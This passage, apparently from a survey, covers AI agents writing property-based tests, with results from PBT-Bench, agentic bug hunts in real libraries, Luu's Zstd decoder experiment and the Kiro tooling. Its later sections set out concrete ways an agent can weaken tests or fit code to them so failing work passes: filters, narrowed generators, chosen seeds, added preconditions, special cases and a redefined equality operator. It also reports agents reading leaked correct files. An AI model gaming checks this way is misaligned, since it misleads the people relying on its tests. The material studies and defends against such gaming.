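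Jing and colleagues wrote an intermediate prompt to find out which part of the longer one mattered. It keeps the requirement to use Hypothesis and the instruction to cover the specification instead of hunting for one bug, but leaves out the list of property kinds, the target of five functions and the step-by-step template.

| Model | Open-ended | Intermediate | Full Hypothesis prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
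| Opus 4.8 | 39.3% | 80.8% | 81.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 53.5% | 71.3% | 78.0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 78.0% | 79.3% | 84.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.1% | 49.6% | 60.9% |

The numbers differ slightly from the previous table because each row includes only problems with results for all three prompts. Almost all of Opus's gain came with the intermediate prompt, so explaining what properties look like added little. Qwen benefited from both steps. DeepSeek's drop is partly due to the 22% of its runs with the intermediate prompt that produced no test file. On problems where it always produced one, its recall rose from 59% to 62% and then to 71%.

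The intermediate prompt changes two things at once, the kind of test and the goal. For Opus, the experiment filled only two of four possible combinations:

| | Write a failing test | Cover the whole specification |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 39.3% | Not tested |
| Properties | Not tested | 80.8% |

Jing and colleagues think the goal is the likely cause, though they say their design can't separate its effect from that of Hypothesis. Opus's behaviour supports this explanation, since an agent that stops after one bug will miss the rest whatever kind of test it writes. Sonnet 4.6's results also support it. Sonnet typically wrote eight test functions even with the open-ended prompt, and the intermediate prompt made no significant difference to its recall. Running Opus with instructions to cover the whole specification with examples would settle the question fairly cheaply, as the two existing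 runs with the open-ended prompt cost $113.

Thoroughness probably doesn't explain all of the difference between the two kinds of test. With the Hypothesis prompt, Sonnet found 317 of the 365 bugs in at least two of three runs. Adding the bugs it found that often with examples raised the total to 347. Requiring two runs makes it less likely that the extra 30 were lucky finds from more attempts. This is much better evidence for combining the two kinds of test than the two additional bugs in Tanaka and colleagues' study.

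### Harder bugs reduce the advantage

Jing and colleagues gave each bug a difficulty level based on how specific the inputs have to be. Level 1 bugs need at most one condition, such as a value in a certain range. Level 2 bugs need several conditions at once. Level 3 bugs involve several function calls or a comparison between runs. The table averages the results of the eight original models, with Opus 4.8 in a separate column:

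| Level | Bugs | Open-ended prompt | Hypothesis prompt | Opus 4.8, Hypothesis prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87 | 59% | 73% | 88% |
| 2 | 184 | 55% | 66% | 83% |
| 3 | 94 | 48% | 55% | 76% |

The average advantage of the Hypothesis prompt falls from 14 points at level 1 to 7 at level 3, even though hard bugs are the ones people are least likely to find with a few examples. A random search can find such a bug only if its generator can produce the right combination, and Jing and colleagues trace most of the failures they sampled under this prompt to generators or filters that missed it.

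For Opus, the advantage grows slightly, from 43 points to 50. This fits its tendency to stop early, since the first bug it finds is likely to be easy.

### Which faults suit which kind of test

Properties are best suited to finding faults that affect many inputs of a kind the author didn't consider, in code whose results are easy to check. The faulty quicksort and the dictionary function that ignored later keys are both examples.

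Examples are better when the requirement names a specific case, such as a text that ends in two spaces. If a generator picks each character from 95 printable ones, about one string in 9,000 ends in exactly two spaces, so 100 strings have about a 1% chance of including one. Someone who has read the rule about double spaces can write that case down as an example. A generator restricted to the letter "a" and the space would also find the bug almost every time, but its author would need to have the same case in mind.

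Examples also suit faults in a constant or a format, such as the wrong byte order that the round-trip test could not detect.

Either properties or examples can be better at catching boundary faults. One mutant in Canedo's simulator changed a limit from "at most 14,000 feet" to "below 14,000 feet", which changes the result only at exactly 14,000. The examples missed it. After Canedo repaired a property's expected value, that property caught the mutant because its generator drew altitudes in whole thousands of feet. If such a generator picks uniformly from 0 to 40,000 feet, 100 draws have a 91% chance of including 14,000. If it picked in steps of one foot, the chance would be 0.25%.

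Neither properties nor examples find bugs in behaviour that no test exercises. One of the two PBT-Bench bugs that none of the eight original models found reliably is in bidict, a library for two-way dictionaries. Calling `update()` on a non-empty bidict with another bidict as the argument replaces the contents instead of merging them. Once a test makes this call, about 70% of random inputs trigger the bug, and a single ordinary example probably would too, but the agents rarely tested it. The remedy is to check that every documented operation has a test.

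A project can test the same function with both properties and examples. Adding the inputs 0 and −1 to a property through `@example` would have caught the prime-number bug that the properties missed, provided the property also specified the right answer for numbers below 1.

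## How well AI agents write property-based tests

PBT-Bench can measure the share of bugs an agent finds because Jing and colleagues planted the bugs. Nobody knows how many bugs a real library has, so studies of real code mostly measure how many of an agent's reports are correct. An early study, *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (2023), gave language models the documentation of a Python function, asked for up to five properties, and then asked for a test of each. According to Naziri and colleagues, only 42% of the best model's tests ran without error and passed. Unlike agents, the models could not run their tests and correct them.

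### From reading the code to reporting a bug

Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, built their agent by writing a long prompt for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The user names a Python file, module or function, and the agent goes through six steps:

1. Work out what kind of target it is.
2. Read the code, its documentation and the code that calls it.
3. Propose properties.
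4. Write Hypothesis tests for the most promising ones.
5. Run the tests and triage the results.
6. Write a bug report with the failing test, the shrunk input, a short script that reproduces the failure and, where possible, a fix.

In step 3, the agent may propose a property only if the code's documentation, its comments or the way other code uses it shows that the code is meant to have that property.

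Triage is meant to remove false alarms. For each failure, the agent checks whether it happens again with the same input, whether real callers could supply that input, whether the code promises the property, and whether the bug would affect users. If the failure looks like a false alarm, the agent revises the test and runs it again. The agent also has to check that passing tests are meaningful. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues describe a run in which the agent noticed that it had wrapped a whole test in a block that caught every error. Without the block, the test failed and revealed a bug.

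### 984 reports on 100 Python packages

The agent, using Claude Opus 4.1, tested 933 modules from 100 packages. Thirty packages were hand-picked, half of them from Python's standard library, and the other 70 were sampled at random from the 5,000 most downloaded. The agent wrote 984 bug reports for $5,474, or $5.56 each.

Opus 4.1 then scored all the reports, and Maaz and colleagues reviewed 50 drawn at random from the top 80%. They judged 28 (56%) valid and 16 (32%) both valid and worth reporting. With an improved scoring guide, 21 reports received full marks, and 18 of those (86%) were valid.

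The 56% is probably too high for the full set, because the sample left out the lowest-scoring fifth. If none of those reports were valid, the overall rate would be 45%, and a valid bug would cost about $12 instead of the $10 that Maaz and colleagues calculate. Neither cost includes human time. In a later phase, they paid three experts to review the most serious reports, which took an average of an hour per bug. The reports are also hard for people to judge. In the original review, the two reviewers' agreement was only 0.31 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) before they discussed their differences.

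Maaz and colleagues sent five of the most interesting bugs to the packages' maintainers:

| Package | Property | What the agent found | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| NumPy | Samples from the Wald distribution are never negative | Some samples are negative | Patch merged |
| AWS Lambda Powertools | The pieces of a split dictionary combine into the original | Every piece is a copy of the first | Patch merged |
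| tokenizers | Colour codes have a valid format | A closing parenthesis is missing | Patch merged |
| CloudFormation CLI | Different lists have different hashes | All lists have the same hash | Patch submitted |
| dateutil | Easter falls on a Sunday | Some dates are not Sundays | Behaviour intended |

The dateutil property fails for the Julian Easter of 2480, even though it sounds obviously true. The function returns 19 April, which is a Sunday in the Julian calendar, but Python's date type uses the modern calendar, in which that date is a Friday. The test printed in the agent's report couldn't have detected this because its `except Exception: pass` also catches failed assertions, so the agent must have found the date some other way.

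The CloudFormation bug is real, but the property is false. The function hashes a list's elements and tries to sort the hashes, so it is apparently meant to ignore order. After the agent's suggested fix, [0, 1] and [1, 0] would have the same hash, so the test would still fail.

The property the agent tested in NumPy, that samples are never negative, was correct but weak. The agent suggested replacing negative samples with zero, which would satisfy the property without correcting the calculation. Maaz and colleagues traced the error to a loss of numerical precision and rewrote the formula. The Hypothesis project reports that NumPy released their fix in version 2.3.4. The project has since turned the agent's prompt into a command for Claude Code.

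A flawed property can still be useful for finding bugs, because a person can check whether the counterexample reveals a bug. An acceptance test needs a better property, because a false one would reject correct code and a weak one would accept an incorrect fix.

### Ten programs, from compilers to databases

Naziri and colleagues ran the same agent, now with Claude Opus 5, on two programs in each of five domains:

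- Deep learning libraries: JAX and PyTorch
- Databases: PostgreSQL and ArangoDB
- System software: OpenSSH and cronie
- Compilers: GCC and Clang
- Engines that run language models for many users: vLLM and SGLang

Most of these programs take text in their own language, so the agent had to generate valid queries, configuration files or C programs. For each of the databases, system software and compilers, the researchers supplied a small harness that runs the program and returns its output. Each harness took about 30 minutes to write with a model's help.

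The agent tested 742 features, one at a time, and the researchers filed 180 bug reports:

| Status | Reports |
|---|---|
| Confirmed and new | 65 (23 already fixed) |
| Confirmed, but someone else had reported it | 44 |
| Rejected | 3 |
| Awaiting a decision | 68 |

A model could appear to find a bug that it had read about in training. To prevent this, the researchers counted a known bug only if its first public report came after the model's training data ended. They also blocked access to the web and to each program's history. The 44 duplicates, which the maintainers already knew about, are therefore evidence that the agent finds real bugs.

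Only 24 of the 180 bugs were crashes, uncaught exceptions or hangs. The others produced wrong results, which a tool that checks only for crashes would miss. For instance, ArangoDB returned null instead of an empty string when asked to replace text in an empty string.

Such tools still find more crashes and cover more code. MetaMut, a fuzzer for compilers, found 23 crashes in GCC and Clang, while the agent's tests found four different ones. The agent's tests reached only 73–79% as many branches of the compilers' code as MetaMut did. This comparison favours MetaMut, because it exercised each compiler as a whole, while the agent wrote tests for 30 features of each.

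### 30% of raw failures and 2% of filed reports

In a separate experiment, Naziri and colleagues ran the agent's finished tests for 30 minutes per program and collected 627 distinct failures. Two of the researchers examined a random sample of 30 and judged 9 to be real bugs, or 30% (95% confidence interval 17–48%). Yet maintainers rejected only 3 of the 180 filed reports, or 2%.

The 30% figure describes the failures before any filtering. In the bug hunt, another agent first discarded apparent false alarms and merged duplicates. Before reporting a candidate to the maintainers, the researchers read it, reproduced it on the newest version and wrote a standalone example.

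This filtering had to be very selective. The raw failures contained 3 real bugs for every 7 false alarms, while the reports with a decision contained 109 confirmed bugs and 3 rejections. If the bug hunt began with the same mixture as the raw failures, a real bug was about 85 times as likely as a false alarm to pass the filter. The 2% may also rise, and would reach 39% if maintainers rejected every pending report. The researchers did not review what the triage agent discarded, so it may have discarded real bugs too.

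The 30% figure matters more to a team that wants to accept or reject code automatically, because most failures will be false alarms unless someone filters them.

### What the agent checks, and where it gets its properties

Naziri and colleagues also classified a sample of 500 of the agent's tests. The table sets them beside the 367 human-written tests that de Oliveira and colleagues studied, with the categories matched as closely as possible:

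| What the test checks | Agent | Python projects |
|---|---|---|
| A condition on one outcome, including expected errors | 54% | 43% |
| A relation between runs | 21% | 7% |
| Agreement with another implementation | 19% | 30% |
| A round trip | 4% | 14% |
| No crash | 2% | 4% |

The agent's tests compared related runs about three times as often as the tests in Python projects did. Part of the difference comes from the programs being tested, since a compiler has few operations with an inverse, and a language model's response has no single correct value to compare it with. But the agent clearly wrote more than crash tests.

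The property came from documentation in 78% of the tests and from source code in 14%. The engines for language models were the exception, at 56% and 38%. A property taken from a manual can contradict what the program does, and such a contradiction led the agent to the wrong day in cronie's list of upcoming runs.

### Luu's agents test their own decoder

The results look much worse when an agent tests code it has just written. In September 2026, Dan Luu published an experiment in which GPT-5.6 Sol implemented the compression format Zstd in Rust. Luu reused the task from an earlier comparison of programming languages. Agents in that comparison received the format's public specification and a list of corrections, and had to write a complete decoder without seeing the tests.

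The new experiment had 26 prompt conditions, including "Use QuickCheck", "Use Lean 4", "Make no mistakes" and a default with no extra instructions. Luu also tried four skills, which are files of instructions that an agent can load. Luu ran each condition 80 times at each of two effort levels, and the score was the share of runs that passed every hidden test.

No condition did dramatically better than the rest, and the default was well above average. Luu looked at what the agents had done and found that they mostly wrote ordinary tests and used the named technique superficially:

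| Instruction | What happened in 160 runs |
|---|---|
| QuickCheck | 63 runs checked only one property |
| Fuzzing | 10 runs generated structured inputs, and half of those found real bugs |
| Differential testing | 135 runs compared something, but none built two full implementations |
| TLA+ (a language for modelling systems) | 159 runs built a model, but Luu found none that led to a change in the Rust code |
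| Kani (a model checker for Rust) | One run caught a non-trivial bug |

Most of the random inputs tested only the same few lines of error handling. Compressed Zstd data begins with four fixed bytes, and random bytes have about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of passing even that check, so the decoder rejected nearly all of these inputs. Random changes to valid files had much the same effect.

Many agents also read a stream of bits in the wrong direction and then tested the decoder with palindromes, which can't reveal the error because they are the same in both directions. Testing `reverse` only on symmetric lists has the same problem.

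The agents with proof tools proved things that did not matter. Verus can prove that Rust code meets a specification, but the agents used it to prove abstract statements instead of properties of their own code. One proof assumed that three numbers were positive and no larger than a limit, and concluded the same thing. The Lean proofs were mostly about arithmetic that was unlikely to be wrong.

A number in the format is `byte1 + (byte2 << 8) + 0x7F00`, but many agents wrote `|`, a bitwise OR, instead of the last `+`. The results differ unless `byte2` is 0 or 128. With `byte1` = 0 and `byte2` = 1, for example, the correct answer is 32,768 and the faulty one is 32,512. Agents told to use logic solvers proved facts about this computation and still wrote the wrong code. A loop over all 65,536 pairs of bytes would have exposed the bug immediately, provided the expected values came from a correct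 reading of the specification.

Proptest, a property-based testing library for Rust, did sometimes find bugs, and its shrinking helped the agents fix them. When Luu asked for property-based testing without naming a library, every agent chose Proptest, and both conditions scored well above average. A short skill that Luu wrote in about two minutes scored highest. In it, Luu told agents to list likely mistakes before writing code and to choose inputs on which the right and wrong readings give different results.

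Luu warns against drawing strong conclusions from the ranking, and a rough calculation supports this. If all 30 prompts had the same 50% chance of success and each was run 80 times, the best and worst success rates would still differ by about 23 percentage points on average. The descriptions of what agents did are therefore more informative than the ranking.

### Why both results can be true

An agent that tests a documented library can compare the manual with the program, both written by other people. If they disagree, one of them probably has a bug. But an agent that misreads the Zstd specification while implementing it will repeat the mistake in its tests. In Luu's differential runs, agents often wrote the same computation twice with the same bug in both copies.

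The two kinds of study also define success differently. Naziri and colleagues filed about one report for every four features. That is an excellent result for a bug hunt, even though most features yielded nothing. In Luu's experiment, a run failed if the hidden tests caught even one remaining bug. Suppose a new program has four bugs and the agent's tests have a 50% chance of finding each, independently. The agent then has a 94% chance of finding at least one bug but only a 6% chance of finding all four.

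The agents also had different amounts of help. Maaz and colleagues' prompt is 290 lines long and includes a triage procedure, and people checked the reports before filing them. Most of Luu's conditions added only a short instruction, and nobody intervened. The models were different too, so no single cause can account for the whole gap.

In *Spec-Driven PBT*, Shukla, Gupta and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that the source of the properties matters. They ran two testing agents, both using Claude Opus 5, on 25 applications that agents had built from written product requirements. One testing agent wrote properties from the requirements before opening the code. The other, adapted from the agent of Maaz and colleagues, saw only the code.

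| | Started from requirements | Code only |
|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 566 | 1,384 |
| Candidate bugs found | 126 | 113 |
| Found by this agent alone | 56 | 43 |

Together the two agents found 169 candidate bugs, but only 70 were found by both. Of the bugs that only the agent with the requirements found, 61% involved wrong calculations or faulty changes of state, such as failing to update data. Of those that only the other agent found, 49% involved badly handled inputs. If the code implements a rule consistently but wrongly, tests derived from the code will pass.

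These are candidates because another Opus 5 agent judged them and only 25 were checked by hand. The two agents' prompts and workflows also differed, so the requirements may not explain the whole difference.

The 113 bugs found from code alone suggest that AI-written code is not in itself the obstacle. The testing agents had not written these applications, whereas Luu's agents had usually written the code they were testing. Using a separate agent for testing might help, but the evidence is mixed. When Luu asked agents to audit their finished decoder, the 42 runs that used a separate agent scored worse than the others, possibly because those runs were already going badly.

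### Properties as feedback during code generation

An agent can also use properties to repair a program before anyone else sees it. He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PGS*, divide the work between a Generator, which writes the program, and a Tester, which works from the problem statement. In each round, the Tester:

1. writes five properties and turns them into code;
2. drops any that reject the correct answers in the problem's public examples;
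3. produces 64 inputs and runs the program on them;
4. sends the Generator the violated property and the failing input with the fewest tokens, the units of text that a model reads.

The Generator then revises the program, for up to five rounds. He and colleagues report that this repairs 1.4 to 1.6 times as many initially wrong programs as the strongest debugging methods. With Claude Sonnet 4, these percentages of problems ended up with a correct program:

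| Benchmark | No feedback | Best other method | PGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 97.2 | 98.5 | 99.1 |
| MBPP | 93.5 | 95.5 | 96.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 63.1 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| CodeContests | 42.1 | 49.9 | 55.9 |

The advantage over the best other method is largest on CodeContests, which consists of difficult competition problems.

Two smaller experiments suggest why this works. On hard LiveCodeBench problems, one repair attempt raised the success rate from 28.1% to 32.0% when the model received only the failing input and the expected and actual outputs. The rate rose to 36.2% when He and colleagues described the same failure as a violated property. Checking an answer was also easier than producing one: on 100 problems, a model wrote a correct program 63% of the time but judged correctness accurately 87% of the time. This may be why much weaker models also worked as Testers. On LiveCodeBench,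 a strong Generator solved 76.5% of the problems when it was also the Tester, and 74.9% and 76.1% when two weaker models were the Testers.

However, the properties were often too weak. In one experiment, 25.3% of the outcomes were wrong answers before the Tester added its checks. With the checks, 12.6% were still wrong answers that no property had exposed. The public examples can't eliminate a weak property, and they can eliminate a false one only if an example contradicts it.

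A generated property can be false and reject a correct program. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026), 2 of 15 generated sets of properties rejected a trusted reference program for converting Roman numerals because they required an error for "IIII". Checking the properties against public examples would have removed this property only if an example included "IIII". In the same paper, property-based tests did no better than tests written from an explicit list of the requirements.

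The results of He et al. are compatible with Luu's. Their system carries out every step of the loop, whereas Luu's agents could follow an instruction loosely. The problems in the table are also much smaller than a Zstd decoder and come with examples of correct answers.

### Kiro: properties from written requirements

Kiro, a programming environment from Amazon Web Services, has an agent that writes a requirements document, extracts properties from it and turns them into tests. Kiro's *Does your code match your spec?* uses the example of a traffic-light simulator in which no two directions may be green at once. The agent turns this rule into a Hypothesis test that applies random sequences of operations and checks the lights after each one. The property is useful but partial, since a simulator that kept every light red would pass.

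Each property links to the requirement it came from, so a reader can compare the two. If a test fails, the user can change the code, the test or the requirement. The property-based tests are optional by default, according to Kiro's *Correctness with Property-based tests*, so a user can finish a project without running any.

The company says it believes property-based testing finds bugs more effectively than example-based testing, but it reports no measurements of Kiro's tests in these accounts. Its documentation acknowledges that a weak or wrong property can pass while the program misbehaves. The study by Shukla and colleagues is independent evidence for starting from requirements, but not for Kiro itself.

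Kiro's *The bug fix paradox* describes a workflow for repairing a bug without breaking anything else. The agent proposes a condition C that is true of exactly the inputs that trigger the bug, and a postcondition P that the repaired program must satisfy. If f is the old program and g the new one, the tests check two properties:

> if C(x), then P(x, g(x))
>
> if not C(x), then g(x) = f(x)

The agent runs both tests on the old program before changing it. The test of P should fail, which confirms that it can detect the bug, and the other test should pass. After the repair, both should pass.

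The result depends on getting C right, because the old program serves as the specification wherever C is false. For the faulty quicksort, C should be "some value occurs more than once". If the agent instead proposes "the first element occurs again later", C is false for [1, 2, 2]. The second test would then require the new program to return [1, 2], as the old one did, and would reject a correct repair. Kiro shows C to the user before it writes any tests, so someone who knows what the function should do can correct it.

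## How agents weaken properties and generators until checks pass

In Kiro's workflow, the user can correct the agent's condition before any test runs. Agents often work without this step, and when a property fails, they decide for themselves whether to change the code or the test. Suppose an agent has written the faulty quicksort and Hypothesis reports the counterexample [0, 0]. Changing `>` to `>=` would fix the bug. Adding `unique=True` to the generator, which restricts it to lists without repeats, would also make the test pass, but the function would still drop repeated elements.

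### What counts as weakening

P(x, f(x)) must be true for every x in D. An input x with a result y is a violation if x is in D and P(x, y) is false. For sorting, the input [0, 0] with the result [0] is a violation.

A change weakens a check if it makes the check less likely to report some real violation. A change repairs a check if it removes a false positive without making the check less likely to report any real violation.

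Both definitions refer to the requirement, not the old version of the check. Suppose a test wrongly requires `quicksort` to raise an error for the empty list. Deleting that test lets more programs pass, but it is a repair because the domain includes the empty list. A change can also weaken a check against one bug and strengthen it against another. For example, narrowing the range of generated integers makes repeats more common but may leave out negative numbers.

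The check that actually runs has four parts that an agent can loosen:

- the inputs that the generator can draw and the filters let through
- the property
- the number of draws, n
- the response to a failure

Let p be the probability that one draw exposes the bug, and r the probability that a failure, once found, makes the check fail. For independent draws, the chance that the check reports the bug is

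> r × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

A narrower generator or a weaker property can reduce p, fewer examples reduce n, and code that catches the error reduces r. Reducing any of them to zero hides the bug completely.

### Getting the faulty quicksort past its test

Take a test that draws 100 lists of ten integers from 1 to 1,000 and checks `is_sorted_copy`. With uniform draws, 4.4% of the lists contain a repeat. The table shows how several edits would affect the test:

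| Change | Part of the check | Chance of revealing the bug |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 98.9% |
| Check only that the output is ordered | Property | 0% |
| Compare the sets of values instead of their counts | Property | 0% |
| Add `unique=True` to the generator | Inputs | 0% |
| Add `assume(len(set(xs)) == len(xs))` | Inputs | 0% |
| Draw lists of three elements instead of ten | Inputs | 26% |
| Draw 10 lists instead of 100 | Number of draws | 36% |
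| Draw 10 lists, and accept the code if any of three runs passes | Draws and response | 5% |
| Catch the `AssertionError` and continue | Response | 0% |

The row with three runs assumes that Hypothesis's database is off, since it would otherwise replay the counterexample. Hypothesis produces more repeats than uniform draws do, so the real chances would be higher in the nonzero rows.

Some of these edits look harmless. The call to `assume()` discards only 4.4% of the lists, far too few to trigger Hypothesis's health check. Using fewer examples or shorter lists is a legitimate way to make a test faster. But with ten lists the faulty function passes 64% of the time, so an agent that reruns the test after such a change may well see it pass and conclude the problem is gone.

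An agent could also leave these settings alone and choose a random seed that makes the test pass. About 1.1% of seeds produce 100 lists without a repeat, so finding one by trying seeds one at a time would take about 91 attempts on average. Hard-coding that seed would then make the test pass every time. If the test generates only ten lists, most seeds work.

A change can weaken a property even if the test still catches the bug at hand. If an agent replaces the permutation check with a check that the output and input have the same length, the chance of exposing the faulty quicksort stays at 98.9%, but a function that returns the first element n times can now pass.

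Runtime contracts offer another route, because an agent can shift the blame to the caller:

```python
@icontract.require(lambda xs: len(set(xs)) == len(xs))   # added
@icontract.snapshot(lambda xs: xs[:])
@icontract.ensure(lambda OLD, result: is_sorted_copy(OLD.xs, result))
def sort_integers(xs):
    return quicksort(xs)
```

The call `sort_integers([2, 1, 2])` still raises an error, but the error is now a precondition failure. Under Meyer's rule, a failed precondition means a bug in the caller, so a programmer who investigates will start in the wrong place. The new precondition would also stop a tool such as icontract-hypothesis, which infers its generator from the preconditions, from testing the function on lists with repeats.

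### Fitting the code to an unchanged check

An agent can also leave the check alone and write code that passes it for the wrong reason. If a test asserts that `quicksort([2, 1, 2]) == [1, 2, 2]`, the agent can add this to the function:

```python
if xs == [2, 1, 2]:
    return [1, 2, 2]
```

An agent that adds a special case to pass a test has found a wrong program that the test already accepted. The test is no weaker, because it accepts exactly the same programs as before. A reviewer can find a weakened check by comparing the old and new test files, but has to read the program to find a special case.

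*ImpossibleBench* (2025), by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, describes two subtler tricks. A function can count its calls and return different results for the same input. It can also return an object that redefines `==` so that every comparison is true. The second trick would make `assert quicksort(xs) == sorted(xs)` pass for every list that Hypothesis draws. It is a borderline case of weakening, since the test's text is unchanged but its `==` no longer compares anything. Redefining `==` on the returned list would not be enough to get past `is_sorted_copy`, which counts the elements instead of comparing the lists directly.

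### When narrowing a generator is right

Weakening is hard to prevent because false alarms are common, so agents sometimes have a good reason to edit a failing test. In the sample that Naziri and colleagues examined, 70% of an agent's raw failures were not bugs. An agent that dismissed every failure as a false alarm would have been right most of the time but would have hidden every bug. An agent that never edited a test would change correct code to satisfy a false property.

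In the study by Naziri and colleagues, some tests narrow their generators in justified ways that can't hide a violation. In cronie's configuration files, a range such as 2-5 can stand for several hours or days, and the manual requires the first number to be no larger than the second. The agent's generator therefore discards ranges such as 5-2. For Clang, the agent tested two functions that round a memory address to a multiple of a given number. According to the manual, their behaviour is undefined at run time if that number isn't a power of two, so the generator draws only powers of two.

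The Clang test also has a restriction that the manual doesn't support. A rounded address may lie inside the array or one position past its end, but the test discards every result past the end because the test program reads the byte at the rounded address, and there is no valid byte to read there. The test therefore can't find a bug that affects only those results. Under the definition above, adding this filter to a test that could otherwise check them would be a weakening. A separate test could check them by computing the address without reading from it.

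### A test based on documentation

These examples suggest a way to tell a repair from a weakening without knowing why the agent made the change. It consists of three questions:

1. Is there a passage in the documentation that puts the failing input outside the domain, or that shows that nobody promised the property for it?
2. Does the change exclude only the inputs or requirements that the passage rules out?
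3. If the passage prescribes some other behaviour for those inputs, such as an error, does another test check it?

If all three answers are yes, the change is a repair (the third question doesn't apply if the behaviour is undefined). If the change removes even one input for which the documentation guarantees the property, it is a weakening. For a generator, let G be the set of inputs the old version could draw and G′ the set the new version can draw. Narrowing is safe when no input in G but outside G′ belongs to D and the new version doesn't draw any of the remaining inputs less often.

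| Excluded inputs | Documentation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Lists with repeats, for `quicksort` | The domain is every finite list of integers | Weakening |
| Ranges such as 5-2, for cronie | The first number must not exceed the second | Repair |
| Numbers that aren't powers of two, for Clang | Behaviour undefined at run time | Repair |
| Addresses one past the end, for Clang | Allowed | Weakening |
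| Lists containing NaN, for a function that sorts "numbers" | Unclear | Undecided |

NaN ("not a number") is a floating-point value that results from calculations such as infinity minus infinity. It is not less than, equal to or greater than any number, so no arrangement of [NaN, 0] satisfies the ordering check, and every sorting function fails the test on this input. The test has to change, but one team may want the function to reject NaN and another may want NaN at the end of the list. The person who owns the requirement has to choose, because an agent that excludes NaN would be making that decision for them.

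The passage also has to be older than the failure, or at least come from someone other than the agent. Otherwise an agent could add "xs must not contain duplicates" to the function's description and then cite it. The code is an equally poor source, because the faulty quicksort correctly sorts only lists with distinct elements, and one could infer from this that it expects them.

Comparing a check with the documentation can show whether the check is correct, but not why the agent changed it. The filter in the Clang test has an innocent explanation, but it still lets through a bug past the end of the array. An agent that changes a test only to make it pass may happen to exclude an input that really is invalid, and that change is still a repair.

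The main weakness of this approach is that many functions have little documentation, especially those an agent has just written from a one-line request. For these functions, a large share of cases will be undecided, and someone will have to answer questions the request left open.

### Three explanations for the same edit

Motive doesn't determine whether an edit is a weakening, but it does affect how often to expect one. An agent might exclude repeated elements from the sorting test for any of these reasons:

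- **Lack of skill.** The agent adds `unique=True` out of habit and doesn't notice that this removes valid inputs.
- **Motivated reasoning.** The agent sees [0, 0] fail and accepts a poor argument for calling it invalid, for instance that the lists probably contain customer numbers, which are unique. It would not have accepted this argument if the test had been passing.
- **Deliberate gaming.** The agent recognizes that [0, 0] is valid and excludes it anyway to get a pass.

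The edited file looks the same whether the agent lacked skill, engaged in motivated reasoning, or gamed the check. One way to separate these explanations is to compare the agent's edits when its task is to find bugs, so that a failing test counts as success, with its edits when its task is to get the tests to pass. An unskilled agent should exclude valid inputs about equally often in both. If the agent excludes them more often when it needs the tests to pass, motivated reasoning or gaming is the more likely cause. Telling those two apart requires evidence of what the agent recognized, such as its written reasoning, which may not be accurate.

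### Agents that filtered out the bugs they were looking for

PBT-Bench provides evidence about lack of skill, because its agents had to write tests that fail, so excluding an input that triggers a bug could only lower their score. Jing and colleagues sampled 160 missed bugs, 20 for each of the eight original models under the Hypothesis prompt, and sorted them by cause. Misuse of `assume()` accounted for 31%, and generators whose range didn't cover the triggering inputs accounted for another 31%. Most of the rest came from wrong assertions (21%) or tests that used the faulty library to compute expected values (14%).

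One of the misses is almost identical to the quicksort example. A bug in html5lib, a library for parsing web pages, appeared only when two values were equal, and the test began with `assume(val1 != val2)`. Another test, for a library of sorted collections, discarded every search for a value already in the collection, although the bug affected searches for duplicates. In one of the range errors, a text generator left out the control characters that triggered the bug. Another test used too wide a range. It drew the expiry time of a cached item from all integers, so it had almost no chance of hitting the exact second at which the bug appeared.

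| Model | Misused `assume()` | Wrong range |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 75% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 50% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 25% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 40% | 20% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 40% | 40% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 5% | 20% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 50% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0% | 45% |

Each percentage is a share of only 20 misses, so small differences mean little. But the three models that found the most bugs with this prompt (Sonnet, Qwen 3.6 Plus and GLM) all misused `assume()` often, while the two that found the fewest rarely or never did. Jing and colleagues suggest this happens with Sonnet and GLM because they are proficient enough with Hypothesis to write elaborate generators but are also quick to filter out inputs.

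These are shares of missed bugs, not of all tests. Multiplying each model's share by its overall miss rate suggests that misused filters made the agents miss about 9% of the planted bugs on average. This estimate is rough and probably a little high, since some misses came from runs that produced no test file.

The classification is also approximate. A program assigned the causes by searching the test files for patterns such as calls to `assume()` and checking which library versions each test passed on. Neither signal proves that a filter removed the inputs that trigger the bug, so the 31% may include some harmless filters.

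Even so, the results show that agents exclude valid inputs when they have good reason not to. So a team that finds a filter that does this in an agent's acceptance test can't conclude that the agent was cheating. Teams also can't assume that a well-intentioned agent will write an adequate generator.

### A prompt that invited cheating

Jing and colleagues also checked for deliberate cheating in 30 runs of Sonnet 4.6 with a prompt that explicitly encouraged it. The agent found the usual share of bugs, 85–93%, and no run showed signs of an attack, such as a test that checks which version of the library is installed.

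With no cases in 30 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 9.5% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval), and the result covers only one model. More importantly, cheating on this benchmark means making a test fail on the faulty library without finding the bug, and weakening a property would not help with that. The result is mildly reassuring about this model's honesty but provides no evidence about what it would do if it needed the tests to pass.

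An early version of the same project's benchmark sometimes accidentally left backup copies of the original, correct files where agents could read them. According to the logs, agents opened, compared or searched such files in 383 of 4,800 runs (8%), although those runs used the ordinary prompts. Some of this may have been unintentional, because searching a whole folder would also count. Jing and colleagues repeated the affected runs without the backups and found no detectable effect on the results.

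### Finding a failure and then avoiding it

Naziri and colleagues give a clear example of an agent narrowing a generator after a failure. While testing PyTorch's `torch.fft.ifftshift`, which rearranges an array's elements along chosen dimensions, the agent found that calls with no dimensions to rearrange failed. It reported the failure, but its final test no longer generated such calls.

For a bug hunt this can be reasonable. A test that keeps stopping at a known failure may never reach the next one, and the report still records the known one. But a team that kept only the final test and used it to accept new versions of the function would miss the known failure. Naziri and colleagues conclude that evaluations should look at an agent's reports as well as its final tests. We can't tell from one case how often this happens, and nothing in their account suggests that the agent tried to hide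 the failure.

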